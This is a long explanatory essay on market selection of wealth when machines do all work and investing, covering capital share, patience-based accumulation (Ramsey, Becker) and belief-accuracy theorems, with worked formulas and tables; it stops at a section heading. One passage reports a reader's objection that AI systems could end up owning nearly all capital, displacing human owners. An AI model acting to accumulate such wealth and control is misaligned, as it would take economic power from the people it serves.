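# Which Values Come to Control Wealth When Machines Do All Investing

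## Why saving and investing habits matter more when capital earns nearly all income

Market selection is the shift of wealth, through saving and trading alone, towards owners with certain traits. Owners who spend a smaller share of their wealth each year, or earn a higher return on it, slowly become richer than others, and even a small difference leaves them with nearly all the wealth if it lasts long enough. Economists developed the theory for firms and for traders in financial markets. It would apply to whole societies if machines did all productive work and all investing, because people would then get nearly all their income from what they own.

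Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace the idea to a dispute about firms. Critics of standard theory objected that managers lack the information to maximise profit. Around 1950 the economists Armen Alchian and Stephen Enke replied, as Milton Friedman did in 1953, that managers need not calculate anything, because a firm that happens to act like a profit maximiser gains resources and grows while others shrink. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the reasoning to asset markets, where better forecasters would accumulate wealth and so bring prices closer to true values. Economists largely accepted this without proof for decades, and when they began to check, the results were mixed. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that firms which maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in the end. The results for traders were more favourable to the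 idea. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, proved that among equally patient traders in complete markets (where people can buy and sell a claim on every possible future event), those with correct beliefs end up with the wealth.

### The capital share

An economy's income goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, and to owners of capital as profits, interest, dividends and rent. Capital means everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to factory equipment. The capital share, the fraction of total income that goes to owners of capital, has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent in the developed world, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) by Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Their essay started much of the current discussion of who would own an automated economy.

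Statistical offices usually publish the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, rather than the capital share. In the US nonfarm business sector, the labour share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It had been roughly 60 to 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, according to *Fed's Barr* (2026), a Reuters report on a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. A different measure, workers' pay and benefits as a fraction of gross domestic income, was 49.6 percent in the same quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

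Capital's share of income is smaller than the 47.3 percent implied by the official figure, because part of what workers do not receive only replaces worn-out equipment and part goes to governments in taxes on production. The decline in labour's share does not prove that machines have begun to replace labour wholesale. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) lists changes in market structure among the explanations economists have offered for the fall up to 2019.

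### Why accumulation has tended to correct itself

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir reverses the trend. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have mostly been complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. A worker gains a lot from a first hammer but very little from a third. As hammers multiply, the income from each one falls, and workers become scarcer relative to hammers and better paid.

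Whether this correction is strong enough depends on the elasticity of substitution. That is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by one percent relative to the cost of machines. Below one, economists speak of gross complements; above one, of gross substitutes. A standard formula shows the difference:

output = (0.4 × K^ρ + 0.6 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose labour stays at 1 while capital grows, and each unit of capital or labour earns what the last unit adds to output.

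| Capital | Elasticity | Output | Owners' income | Wages | Capital share | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 or 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 25% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.36 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 49% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.01 | 1.64 | 0.7% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 2 | 21.16 | 18.40 | 2.76 | 87% | 0.18 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one half, doubling the capital stock lowers owners' total income and raises wages by more than half. With an elasticity of two, the same doubling raises owners' income by 65 percent. In that case, the return per unit of capital never falls below 0.16, however much capital accumulates, so further saving can remain worthwhile.

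Past evidence favours the view that capital and labour are complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019) of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also concentrate on saving labour, which makes sense only if labour is the bottleneck. If robots and workers were interchangeable, a firm with a hundred workers and a thousand robots would gain ten times more from slightly better robots than from slightly better workers. Piketty's contrary evidence is that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, yet also had a lower capital share. But those governments regulated capital unusually heavily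 at the time, and Matthew Rognlie (2014) found that the pattern reverses after leaving out housing and correcting for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods. The complements view looks well supported, although all these estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people.

### What full automation changes

Under full automation, capital is abundant and every good and service, or a close substitute, can be made without human labour. Trammell and Patel argue that this does not require machines to do jobs that may seem permanently safe, such as those of athletes and musicians. Customers need only accept machine-made alternatives readily enough that they do not shift their spending rapidly towards the human versions as the machine versions become plentiful. People might still work, and their wages might even be high.

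Under these conditions machines can do the work of people, so extra capital no longer runs into a shortage of workers. Its return stops falling towards zero, and capital's share of income rises towards one. The whole argument depends on this step, which could fail. If people remained necessary for even a few important goods, spending would shift towards those goods as everything else became cheap, and labour's share could rise. Even if labour's share fell, wages might not disappear. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would lower the labour share and raise average wages, but would also raise inequality, because so few people own much capital.

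A higher capital share also affects how much people save. Nicholas Kaldor (1955) based a theory of distribution on the observation that people save different fractions of wages and profits, and Luigi Pasinetti (1962) added that workers who save become owners too. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) applies this to machines that do people's work. It argues that when income moves from wages to sources from which people save more, the economy can finance further automation more easily, even where the newest technology lowers output at the margin. In the model in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), automation also raises the return on wealth, and it accounts for part of the observed rise in income and wealth inequality.

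### How one owner's wealth grows relative to another's

Take an owner with wealth W at the start of a year. Over the year the wealth earns a return r, the owner may receive wages, and the owner spends an amount C. Next year's wealth is W × (1 + r) + wages − C. Divide by W, and the growth rate of wealth comes out as

growth of wealth = r + wages/W − C/W.

When wages are negligible, the middle term drops out. Write c for C/W, the fraction of wealth that the owner consumes each year. Then

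growth of wealth = r − c,

and for two owners, A and B,

yearly change in log(W_A/W_B) = (r_A − c_A) − (r_B − c_B).

The second equation is exact if the rates compound continuously and a good approximation if they are small. It follows from accounting alone, without any theory of behaviour. Anything that affects both owners' growth rates equally cancels out. If A and B both earn 6 percent, and A consumes 3 percent of wealth a year while B consumes 4, A's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than B's. The same would be true if both earned 2 percent. For risky investments, r has to be the compound return, because an owner who gains 50 percent and then loses 40 percent ends up with 10 percent less, even though the average of the two returns is a 5 percent gain.

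An owner who lives on capital income alone earns r × W a year, the rate of return times wealth. Wealth therefore grows at r times the saving rate, the fraction of income that the owner reinvests. At a 5 percent return, an owner who saves 80 percent of income sees wealth grow 4 percent a year, and one who saves 60 percent sees it grow 3 percent. At a 50 percent return, the same saving rates produce growth of 40 and 30 percent, so the gap widens from 1 percentage point to 10. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent, so differences in saving rates that hardly matter today could lead to very different fortunes within a few decades.

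Such differences have mattered less so far because of the wage term. Suppose a household saves a tenth of its wages, earns 5 percent on its wealth and consumes 6 percent of that wealth every year. Without wages, its wealth would shrink by 1 percent a year and halve about every 69 years. If its wages grow by 2 percent a year, however, its wealth settles at 0.10/(0.02 + 0.06 − 0.05), or about 3.3 years' wages, and then grows as fast as the wages do. In an economy that also grows by 2 percent, the household keeps its relative position indefinitely, even though it consumes more than its wealth earns. Market selection among owners still happens in an economy where people earn wages, but saving from wages supports the wealth of those who would otherwise fall behind, and the winners capture only a minor part of total income. Trammell and Patel illustrate the latter point with carrots. Two firms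 produce most of America's carrots, but this adds very little to income inequality because carrots account for so little of the country's income.

### Surviving, vanishing and dominating

A wealth share is the fraction of all wealth that one owner or group holds. An owner survives if their wealth share stays above zero in the long run, vanishes if it tends to zero, and dominates if it tends to one. Blume and Easley define survival and vanishing by consumption instead. In their definition, a trader vanishes if their consumption tends to zero, and survives if it keeps returning above some positive level, however low it falls in between. Because total resources in their basic model stay within fixed bounds, a trader whose consumption tends to zero becomes poor both in absolute terms and relative to others.

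In a growing economy, an owner's share of total wealth can shrink toward zero even as the owner gets richer. Suppose one owner's wealth grows by 3 percent a year and everyone else's by 4 percent. After 500 years, the owner's share has fallen to less than a hundredth of what it was, but their fortune has multiplied more than two million times. "Vanishing" in this sense describes how much of the world's resources an owner controls, not whether they live in comfort or hardship.

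### Traits and values

The identity does not explain why people differ in r and c, which the standard model attributes to three traits. The first is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which someone values future wellbeing less than present wellbeing. Patient people have a low discount rate. The second is curvature, or how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, which in this model also measures relative risk aversion. The third is belief accuracy, or how close an investor's probabilities are to the true ones. Patience mainly affects c, beliefs mainly affect r, and curvature affects both.

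Values, by contrast, concern what the wealth is for. Suppose one owner funds cathedrals and another funds malaria nets, but both spend 3 percent of their wealth a year and hold the same portfolio. Spending here includes gifts, since they also leave the fortune. The two fortunes will always grow at the same rate, so market selection favours neither cause. Values affect an owner's share of wealth only when they change how the owner saves or invests. For example, a founder who cares as much about people born in 500 years as about people alive now has a low discount rate because of that moral view.

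### Who inherits, according to Trammell and Patel

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all Americans held their wealth in the same index fund, income inequality would climb towards 0.75 as capital's share of income approached one. But the poorer half keep about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to an automated economy, while the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that households hold. Inequality might therefore settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. The highest on record for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

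Inequality settles at that level only if everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to wealth, saves at the same rate and earns the same return. The rich have historically saved more. They can also buy into young private companies that are closed to small investors, and the share of US corporate capital held in private firms has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. If these differences persist, inequality does not settle at any level.

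Skill at picking investments would eventually stop mattering, because everyone with the same budget for advice could buy the same AI adviser. Willingness to take risks would still differ, and the advantage would probably lie with those who most closely follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Wealth would therefore probably end up with people who start out richest, save most and stay closest to the Kelly rule, provided that they can also bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. This commitment matters because a family that splurged its fortune could no longer earn it back through work. Family trusts already let people leave money to descendants who have no right to spend it quickly, and such arrangements would probably spread.

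Blume and Easley give some reason to doubt the claim about risk. They find that attitudes to risk do not affect who survives in complete markets with bounded resources, but do matter when the economy keeps growing or shrinking. This is compatible with Trammell and Patel's result, which concerns a growing economy, but it shows that the role of risk-taking depends on assumptions in a way that the role of patience does not.

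A reader who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay raised two deeper objections. The first was that AI systems, with their advantage in information, would end up owning the capital themselves, and the human share would fall to roughly nothing. That would change who the owners are, but the arithmetic of r − c would still apply to them. The second was that economists treat preferences as fixed when culture keeps reshaping them. This matters for the thesis because a gap in saving rates has to last for generations before it moves most of the world's wealth. If the grandchildren of thrifty people are on average no thriftier than anyone else, the gap closes and the process starts again from a new distribution. Trammell and Patel's answer would have to rest on how well trusts and other binding arrangements can constrain heirs.

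## Patience: how small differences in saving compound

The oldest argument about lasting gaps in saving concerns patience. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to value an enjoyment less because it comes later, but at the end of the article he worked out what would happen if families valued later enjoyment less, each at a different rate. Society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level", where bliss means the greatest wellbeing that any income can provide. Economists call this the Ramsey conjecture, and usually state it more strictly, as the claim that the most patient people end up owning all the capital.

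### The consumption growth rule

The conjecture follows from a rule about how people spread their spending over time. Imagine an owner who spends one dollar less today, invests it for a year at a return r, and then spends the proceeds. If the owner had already chosen the best possible plan, this small change leaves them neither better nor worse off. They lose the value of one extra dollar of consumption now. They gain 1 + r times the value of an extra dollar next year, scaled down by their discount rate ρ:

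value of a dollar now = value of a dollar next year × (1 + r)/(1 + ρ)

The value of an extra dollar therefore has to fall by about r − ρ a year. It falls as consumption rises, and curvature, written γ, determines how fast: each 1 percent rise in consumption lowers the value of a further dollar by γ percent. It follows that

growth of consumption = (r − ρ)/γ.

At a 5 percent return, an owner with a discount rate of 1 percent and a curvature of 1 plans to increase consumption by 4 percent a year. With a curvature of 2, the same owner plans to increase it by 2 percent. If the discount rate exceeds the return, the owner plans to consume less each year. Ramsey expected such people to use up their capital and then borrow as much as lenders would allow, until they had just enough left after interest to stay alive.

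Owners also differ in curvature, but the effect of patience is easiest to see when everyone has the same curvature, γ. If A and B earn the same return, A's consumption grows faster than B's by (ρ_B − ρ_A)/γ a year. If neither earns wages, their wealth grows as fast as their consumption, so A's wealth also grows faster than B's by the same rate.

The rule assumes that each family's discount rate stays constant. Ramsey thought that any other assumption would set generations against each other. If people in 1928 discounted the first fifty years heavily and later years lightly, they would care almost equally about people in 2000 and in 2050. But people alive in 2000, discounting the same way, would strongly favour themselves over people in 2050 and would spend what their ancestors had meant to pass on.

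### From Ramsey's conjecture to Becker's theorem

In Ramsey's version, families live forever, the amount of labour is constant, and the return falls as capital accumulates. The economy settles only when nobody's consumption is changing. Families with a discount rate below the return keep increasing their consumption until they reach bliss, and families with a discount rate above it keep cutting theirs until they reach subsistence. A finite income is enough for bliss, so all the thrifty families eventually stop saving, and the thrifty class can include many families, some more patient than others.

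If people always want more, patient families keep saving and the return keeps falling. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Robert Becker, 1980) proved the strict version of the conjecture for this case. Households in the model live forever, which amounts to caring about descendants as part of the same family plan. Each household has its own constant discount rate and earns wages, but cannot borrow against future wages. In the steady state, the return equals the lowest discount rate. The most patient household owns all the capital, and every other household spends exactly what it earns.

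Suppose a patient family has a discount rate of 1 percent, an impatient family has a rate of 3 percent, and the return on capital starts at 4 percent. Both families save, so capital grows and the return falls. Once the return drops below 3 percent, the impatient family starts to spend its capital, while the patient family keeps saving until the return reaches 1 percent. By then the impatient family has only its wages.

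Becker's theorem describes a steady state that an economy need not reach. Economists have found examples in which the capital stock cycles forever, and *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* constructs a two-period cycle even for households that can borrow against two periods of future wages. Ramsey thought that even an economy that does settle could take centuries to do so.

Blume and Easley reach a similar result for traders in complete markets without tracking interest rates. They use the discount factor, the number by which a trader multiplies next year's wellbeing to compare it with this year's. If two traders hold the same beliefs, the value of an extra dollar to the impatient one, relative to its value to the patient one, grows each year by a factor equal to the patient trader's discount factor divided by the impatient trader's. With discount rates of 1 and 3 percent, this relative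 value rises about 2 percent a year. Since total resources are bounded, it can keep rising forever only if the impatient trader's consumption tends to zero.

Becker's steady state depends on a falling return, and under full automation the return no longer falls. According to Hayashi, the standard model with a constant return implies that some households' wealth grows without limit, while that of the others shrinks to zero or to a subsistence level. A household's wealth grows if its discount rate is below the return. At a return of 30 percent, nearly everybody would meet that condition, so nearly every owner could grow richer. The most patient would still dominate, because their wealth would grow fastest.

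### A worked example with logarithmic utility

With a curvature of 1, the value of consumption is its logarithm, and an owner consumes a fraction of wealth equal to the discount rate ρ, whatever the return r. The owner's wealth W has to pay for all their future consumption, which starts at C and grows at r − ρ a year. Discounted at r, that consumption has a present value of C/ρ, so C = ρ × W. A higher return makes it more rewarding to wait, but it also makes the owner richer and more willing to spend now, and the two effects cancel exactly.

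Suppose a patient owner with a discount rate of 1 percent and an impatient one with a rate of 3 percent start with equal fortunes. The table compares this rule with another, in which each owner reinvests a fixed fraction of income. The figures assume continuous compounding.

| Return | What stays fixed | Saving rates | Growth of wealth | Yearly shift in relative wealth | Years until 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
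| 5% | Fraction of wealth consumed (1% and 3%) | 80% and 40% | 4% and 2% | 2 points | 230 |
| 30% | Fraction of wealth consumed (1% and 3%) | 97% and 90% | 29% and 27% | 2 points | 230 |
| 30% | Saving rate (80% and 40%) | 80% and 40% | 24% and 12% | 12 points | 38 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by the yearly shift. With a shift of two points a year, the patient owner has 90 percent of the combined wealth after 110 years and 99 percent after 230. If the patient owner starts with 1 percent, it takes 230 years to catch up and another 230 to reach 99 percent.

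A few centuries are therefore enough to separate thrifty families from spendthrift ones, but the most patient family takes far longer to outgrow the second most patient. If their discount rates are 1 percent and 1.1 percent, an even split of wealth between them takes about 4,600 years to become 99 to 1. The strict form of the conjecture applies only to the very long run, and for many centuries a group of fairly patient owners would hold most of the wealth.

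### Whether faster growth speeds up selection

Trammell and Patel warn that high interest rates would make fortunes diverge quickly. Their warning applies to owners who keep their saving rates fixed. Under the logarithmic rule, saving rates rise and converge as the return rises, and relative wealth shifts no faster than it would at lower returns.

The same holds for other values of curvature. Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2019), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, derive the general formula for a household that earns a constant return:

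saving rate = (r − ρ)/(γ × r)

Ramsey had already noticed that the discount rate affects the proportion saved only through its ratio to the return. When the return is far above everybody's discount rate, everybody saves close to 1/γ of income. With γ equal to 2, the owners in the example save 40 and 20 percent of income at a 5 percent return, and 48 and 45 percent at a 30 percent return. In both cases the more patient owner's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster, so equal fortunes take 460 years to reach 99 to 1.

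Fixed saving rates imply rather strange behaviour at high returns. An owner who spends 60 percent of income consumes 3 percent of wealth a year when the return is 5 percent, and 18 percent when it is 30 percent. Someone with logarithmic utility would choose this only if their discount rate had risen sixfold. A person who plans far ahead has no obvious reason to become so much less patient, but habit or a rule might produce this pattern. For example, a trust deed that pays the heirs 60 percent of income every year fixes the saving rate at 40 percent.

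American charitable foundations follow the opposite kind of rule, since the law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel expect this minimum to become nearly meaningless when interest rates are many times higher, because foundations would still grow very fast. But a foundation's share of wealth can shrink even as it grows. A foundation that spends 5 percent a year grows four percentage points a year more slowly than an owner who consumes 1 percent of wealth, whatever the return. If the two start with equal fortunes, the foundation holds 1 percent of their combined wealth after about 115 years. The same foundation would gain on an owner who always saves 80 percent of income if the return were 30 percent, because that owner would consume 6 percent of wealth a year.

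### What the rich actually save

Studies agree that people with high incomes save a larger share of their income. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes (2004) put the saving rate at 17 percent for Americans between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income, 37 percent for the top 5 percent and 51 percent for the top 1 percent, according to figures reproduced in Amir Sufi's lecture slides. Mian, Straub and Sufi find in *The Saving Glut of the Rich* that saving by the top 1 percent has surged since the 1980s and financed much of the rise in middle-class borrowing before 2008. This resembles Ramsey's model, where impatient families borrow from patient ones, although middle-class families also borrow for reasons unrelated to impatience, such as buying a house.

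The gap in saving rates looks different when households are ranked by wealth and capital gains are counted separately from other income. Fagereng and colleagues used Norwegian tax records for 2005 to 2015, which cover the income and assets of the entire population. Without capital gains, households with positive wealth saved about 7 percent of income, whether they were modestly well off or very rich. With lasting capital gains included, the saving rate rose with wealth, from about zero for households with no wealth to 35 percent for the richest 1 percent.

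The difference arises because people hold on to assets that rise in price. Suppose two people each earn $100,000 and save $10,000 of it, and the second also owns $1 million of assets that gain 2 percent a year. The first saves 10 percent of income. If the second spends none of the gains, they save $30,000 out of $120,000, or 25 percent, with no extra effort.

Patience does not seem to be the main explanation for the Norwegian pattern. People who differ in innate patience should also differ in how much they saved in the past, but the pattern remained when Fagereng and colleagues compared households of similar age, income and past saving. The formula above also implies that, apart from temporary price changes, households with the same preferences save the same fraction of income at every level of wealth, and the Norwegian households did not.

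American data show a similar role for capital gains. In *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, Van Langenhove (2025) followed households from 2001 to 2021 and found that the richest tenth saved 53 percent of their after-tax income, including capital gains. More than 80 percent of that saving came from assets that rose in value. Luck explains part of that rate, because he ranks households by their wealth at the end of each period, so families whose investments happened to do unusually well count among the rich. He estimates that this effect accounts for 15 to 32 percent of the measured rate.

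Saving relative to wealth, which is the rate at which a fortune grows, was fairly stable across the upper half of the American wealth distribution, with at most a moderate rise at the top. In Sweden it fell as wealth rose, from 11.4 percent a year for households just below the middle to under 7.4 percent for the richest tenth. These figures do not show the rich pulling away at anything like 12 points a year. But they may understate how fast the rich would pull away without wages, because middle-class households add to their wealth from their pay.

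*Do the Rich Really Save More* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) compared Americans' wealth in 2022 with their lifetime earnings. The ratio of wealth to earnings was much higher at the top, and leaving out unrealised gains reduced the difference but did not remove it. The higher ratios appear consistently only in the top one or two tenths of lifetime earners, and without accumulated gains the ratio is flat over most of the distribution.

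The better of the two descriptions of behaviour depends on what owners do when returns rise, and that depends on the form of the return. The Norwegian households spent about 93 percent of their income, counting interest and dividends but not capital gains, at nearly every level of positive wealth. This resembles a fixed saving rate. They spent very little of their capital gains, even when prices rose year after year, which is closer to the logarithmic rule, under which a higher return does not raise the fraction of wealth that people consume. The rich receive much of their return as capital gains, so the logarithmic rule is probably the better guide to large fortunes. Selection by patience would then move relative wealth by a percentage point or two a year, even in a very fast-growing economy.

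This conclusion is tentative. People in these studies could leave their gains invested because they had wages or dividends to live on, but an owner with neither has to sell assets. Nobody has observed how a whole population saves at returns of 30 percent. If firms paid such returns as dividends and owners spent 93 percent of them, a fortune would grow by only 2 percent a year, compared with 30 percent for an owner who held rising shares and sold none. Whether owners receive their returns as dividends or rising share prices could then matter more than patience.

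### Exceptions to the rule

A limit on borrowing can keep impatient households from falling to subsistence. In Ramsey's economy, they fall to subsistence because they borrow against their future wages. In Becker's, they cannot borrow against their wages, so they own no capital but keep their wages forever. They therefore continue to consume, even though their share of wealth falls to zero. When wages are uncertain, a borrowing limit gives even impatient households a reason to hold some wealth as a reserve for bad years. Full automation largely removes the protection of a borrowing limit, because a household without capital may have no wages.

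Population growth can also leave some capital with less patient people. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, by Bouché and Pakhnin, models an economy in which new households keep arriving with no wealth and existing households do not take them into account. Depending on conditions, either the most patient own all the capital or less patient people also hold some. Wages matter here too, because newcomers without an inheritance need an income to save from.

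Selection for patience would stop if people became more impatient as they grew richer. Hirofumi Uzawa proposed in 1968 that people discount the future more heavily as they become better off, and in such models each household's wealth can settle at a stable level that does not depend on where it started. Suppose the patient owner's discount rate is 1 percent plus 4 percentage points times their share of the wealth, and the impatient owner's is 3 percent plus 4 points times theirs. When the patient owner holds 75 percent of the wealth, both have a discount rate of 4 percent, so their fortunes grow at the same rate and the split stays at 75 to 25.

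Most of the evidence suggests instead that richer households are more patient. Emily Lawrance (1991) and John Warner and Saul Pleeter (2001) found that more educated households, which are also usually richer, tend to discount the future less. If wealth itself makes people more patient, selection speeds up and the starting point matters more. Suppose two families each have a discount rate of 3 percent minus 2 percentage points times their share of the two families' combined wealth. If they start with 60 and 40 percent of the wealth, their discount rates are 1.8 and 2.2 percent. The richer family's wealth then grows 0.4 percentage points a year faster, and this gap widens as its share rises. It comes to dominate only because it started out richer, even though the two families have identical preferences.

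Children may also not inherit their parents' patience. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) models an economy where some people die in each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose discount rates are random and independent of their parents'. More patient people are still richer on average, but they never own everything. The 230 years in the example above require a two-point difference in discount rates to last for seven or eight generations. If the difference lasts for only one generation of 30 years, an even split of wealth becomes 65 to 35.

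## Belief accuracy: how markets move wealth to better forecasters

Equally patient owners can still grow rich at different rates, because they buy different assets when they disagree about the future. The wealth that a worse forecaster loses to a better one is easiest to calculate in a market for bets on single events.

### Claims on a single event

An Arrow security, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, pays $1 if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. If the only uncertainty is a coin toss, there are two Arrow securities, one for heads and one for tails. Any other asset is a bundle of these claims. A share worth $3 after heads and $1 after tails equals three heads claims and one tails claim, so the prices of the claims determine the price of the share. Markets are complete if people can buy all these claims, or enough ordinary assets to build them. For the coin toss, a share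 and a bond are enough. With a thousand possible outcomes, complete markets require a thousand assets, none of which can be built from the others.

An investor with logarithmic utility consumes a fixed fraction of their wealth and divides the rest among the claims in proportion to how likely they think each is to pay. Someone who thinks heads has a 60 percent chance puts 60 cents of each invested dollar on heads, whatever the price. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) describes this as betting one's beliefs and shows that it maximises the growth rate the investor expects.

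Suppose a coin is fair. A correctly believes that heads has a 50 percent chance, and B believes it has a 60 percent chance. Each splits $100 between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. Together they put $110 on heads and $90 on tails, so a claim that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents and one that pays $1 on tails costs 45 cents. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that prices in such a market always equal the average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If the coin lands heads, A has $90.91 and B has $109.09. If it lands tails, A has $111.11 and B has $88.89.

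### Why the ratio of two fortunes drifts

Suppose A puts a fraction a of their investment on the event that happens, and B puts a fraction b on it. A's investment grows by a factor of a divided by the price of the claim, and B's by b divided by the same price. The price cancels out of the comparison, so the ratio W_A/W_B changes by a factor of a/b. Taking logarithms,

change in log(W_A/W_B) = log a − log b.

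Over many rounds, each event s happens in a fraction of rounds close to its true probability p_s. The average change per round is therefore the sum over all events of p_s × (log a_s − log b_s). Adding and subtracting log p_s splits this into two parts:

average change = Σ p_s × log(p_s/b_s) − Σ p_s × log(p_s/a_s).

Each sum is a relative entropy, the average gap between the logarithms of the true probabilities and the believed ones. It is zero for correct beliefs and positive for all others. The logarithm of the wealth ratio therefore drifts by B's relative entropy minus A's. Other traders can change the prices but not this drift.

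In the coin example, A's relative entropy is zero. B's is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.

B's wealth relative to A's rises 20 percent after each heads and falls 20 percent after each tails, so one of each leaves the ratio at 96 percent of its previous value. The ratio therefore shrinks by about 2 percent per toss and halves in about 34 tosses.

| Believed chance of heads (true chance 50%) | Relative entropy | Tosses until relative wealth halves |
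|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 3,465 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 138 |
| 60% | 0.0204 | 34 |
| 70% | 0.0872 | 8 |
| 90% | 0.5108 | 1.4 |

For small errors, the cost is about twice the square of the error, so an error ten times as large costs a hundred times as much. Certainty is the most expensive mistake because an investor who is sure of heads buys no tails claims and loses everything the first time the coin lands tails.

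Luck hides the drift of wealth toward A for a long time. B is still ahead of A in about 30 percent of runs after 34 tosses, 14 percent after 100 and 1 percent after 500. The average ratio of B's wealth to A's never falls, because a few runs in which B is extremely lucky balance the many in which B is nearly ruined.

B also has no reason to stop betting, because by B's own probabilities, B's fortune should grow about 2 percent per toss faster than A's. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) proves, for a broader class of assets, that the best portfolio outgrows any other by the relative entropy between the true probabilities and those that would have made the other portfolio the best choice. It also proves that under those mistaken probabilities, the inferior portfolio appears to have the advantage. Growth therefore depends on the beliefs implied by the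 portfolio, so someone with eccentric opinions who holds the same assets as an accurate forecaster does just as well.

### The theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley

The coin example assumes logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that when everybody saves by the same rule, investors who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually hold all of it, but if nobody invests this way, the best forecasters may not. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let people choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient people, accurate forecasters end up with all the wealth.

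*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) generalised the result, showing that when markets are complete and total resources stay within fixed bounds, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives.

The proof uses Pareto optimality, which means that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Trade in complete markets leads to such an outcome, and every such outcome maximises a weighted sum of everybody's expected wellbeing, with weights that never change. Take any history of events up to date t. If moving a dollar of consumption from B to A in that history would raise the weighted sum, the outcome was not optimal. So the following product must be the same for both:

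weight × (discount factor)^t × probability the person gave this history × value of an extra dollar to that person.

If A and B have the same discount factor, the value of an extra dollar to B, divided by its value to A, must equal a constant times the probability A gave the observed tosses divided by the probability B gave them. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, this probability ratio is about 730 million. The value of an extra dollar to A cannot fall below its value when A consumes everything in the economy. As the ratio grows, the value of an extra dollar to B must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if B's consumption tends to zero.

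Curvature affects only how quickly B's consumption falls. Starting from equal consumption, A consumes 730 million times as much as B after those 1,000 tosses if both have logarithmic utility, and about 27,000 times as much if both have a curvature of 2. The argument depends on resources being bounded. In an economy that grows forever, the value of an extra dollar to A can also fall towards zero, and differences in curvature then help determine who survives.

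*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains why wealth moves to the better forecaster by looking at what each person is willing to sell. B is certain that 60 percent of tosses will be heads in the long run. B therefore thinks a future with 50 percent heads is impossible, and sells all consumption in that future in return for more in the futures B expects. A, who expects 50 percent heads, makes the opposite trade. When half the tosses turn out to be heads, B has nothing left to consume.

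### How much patience makes up for a mistake

In the same equation, patience can offset a wrong belief. Among people who toss the coin once a year, the winner is the one with the lowest sum of log(1 + discount rate) and relative entropy. If A has correct beliefs and a discount rate of 3 percent, A's sum is 0.0296. B's mistake adds 0.0204 to B's sum, so B wins only with a discount rate below about 0.92 percent. An error of ten percentage points in the odds therefore has about the same effect as raising the discount rate by two percentage points.

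With a discount rate of 1 percent, B still loses, but its relative wealth would halve only about every 860 years. With a rate of 0.5 percent, B would end up with all the wealth and the price of a heads claim would settle at 60 cents, even though an investor with correct beliefs traded from the start. A patient society of mistaken investors can therefore have permanently wrong prices.

The comparison also depends on how often people bet. If A and B bet on one toss a month, B's error costs 24 percent a year. B could offset this only with a discount rate of about minus 19 percent, which would mean caring far more about next year than about this one. In the stock market, where opportunities to disagree arise every day, accuracy could matter much more than patience, but only for people who act on their disagreements. An owner who buys and holds a broad portfolio makes few such bets.

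### Learners and the cost of each unknown number

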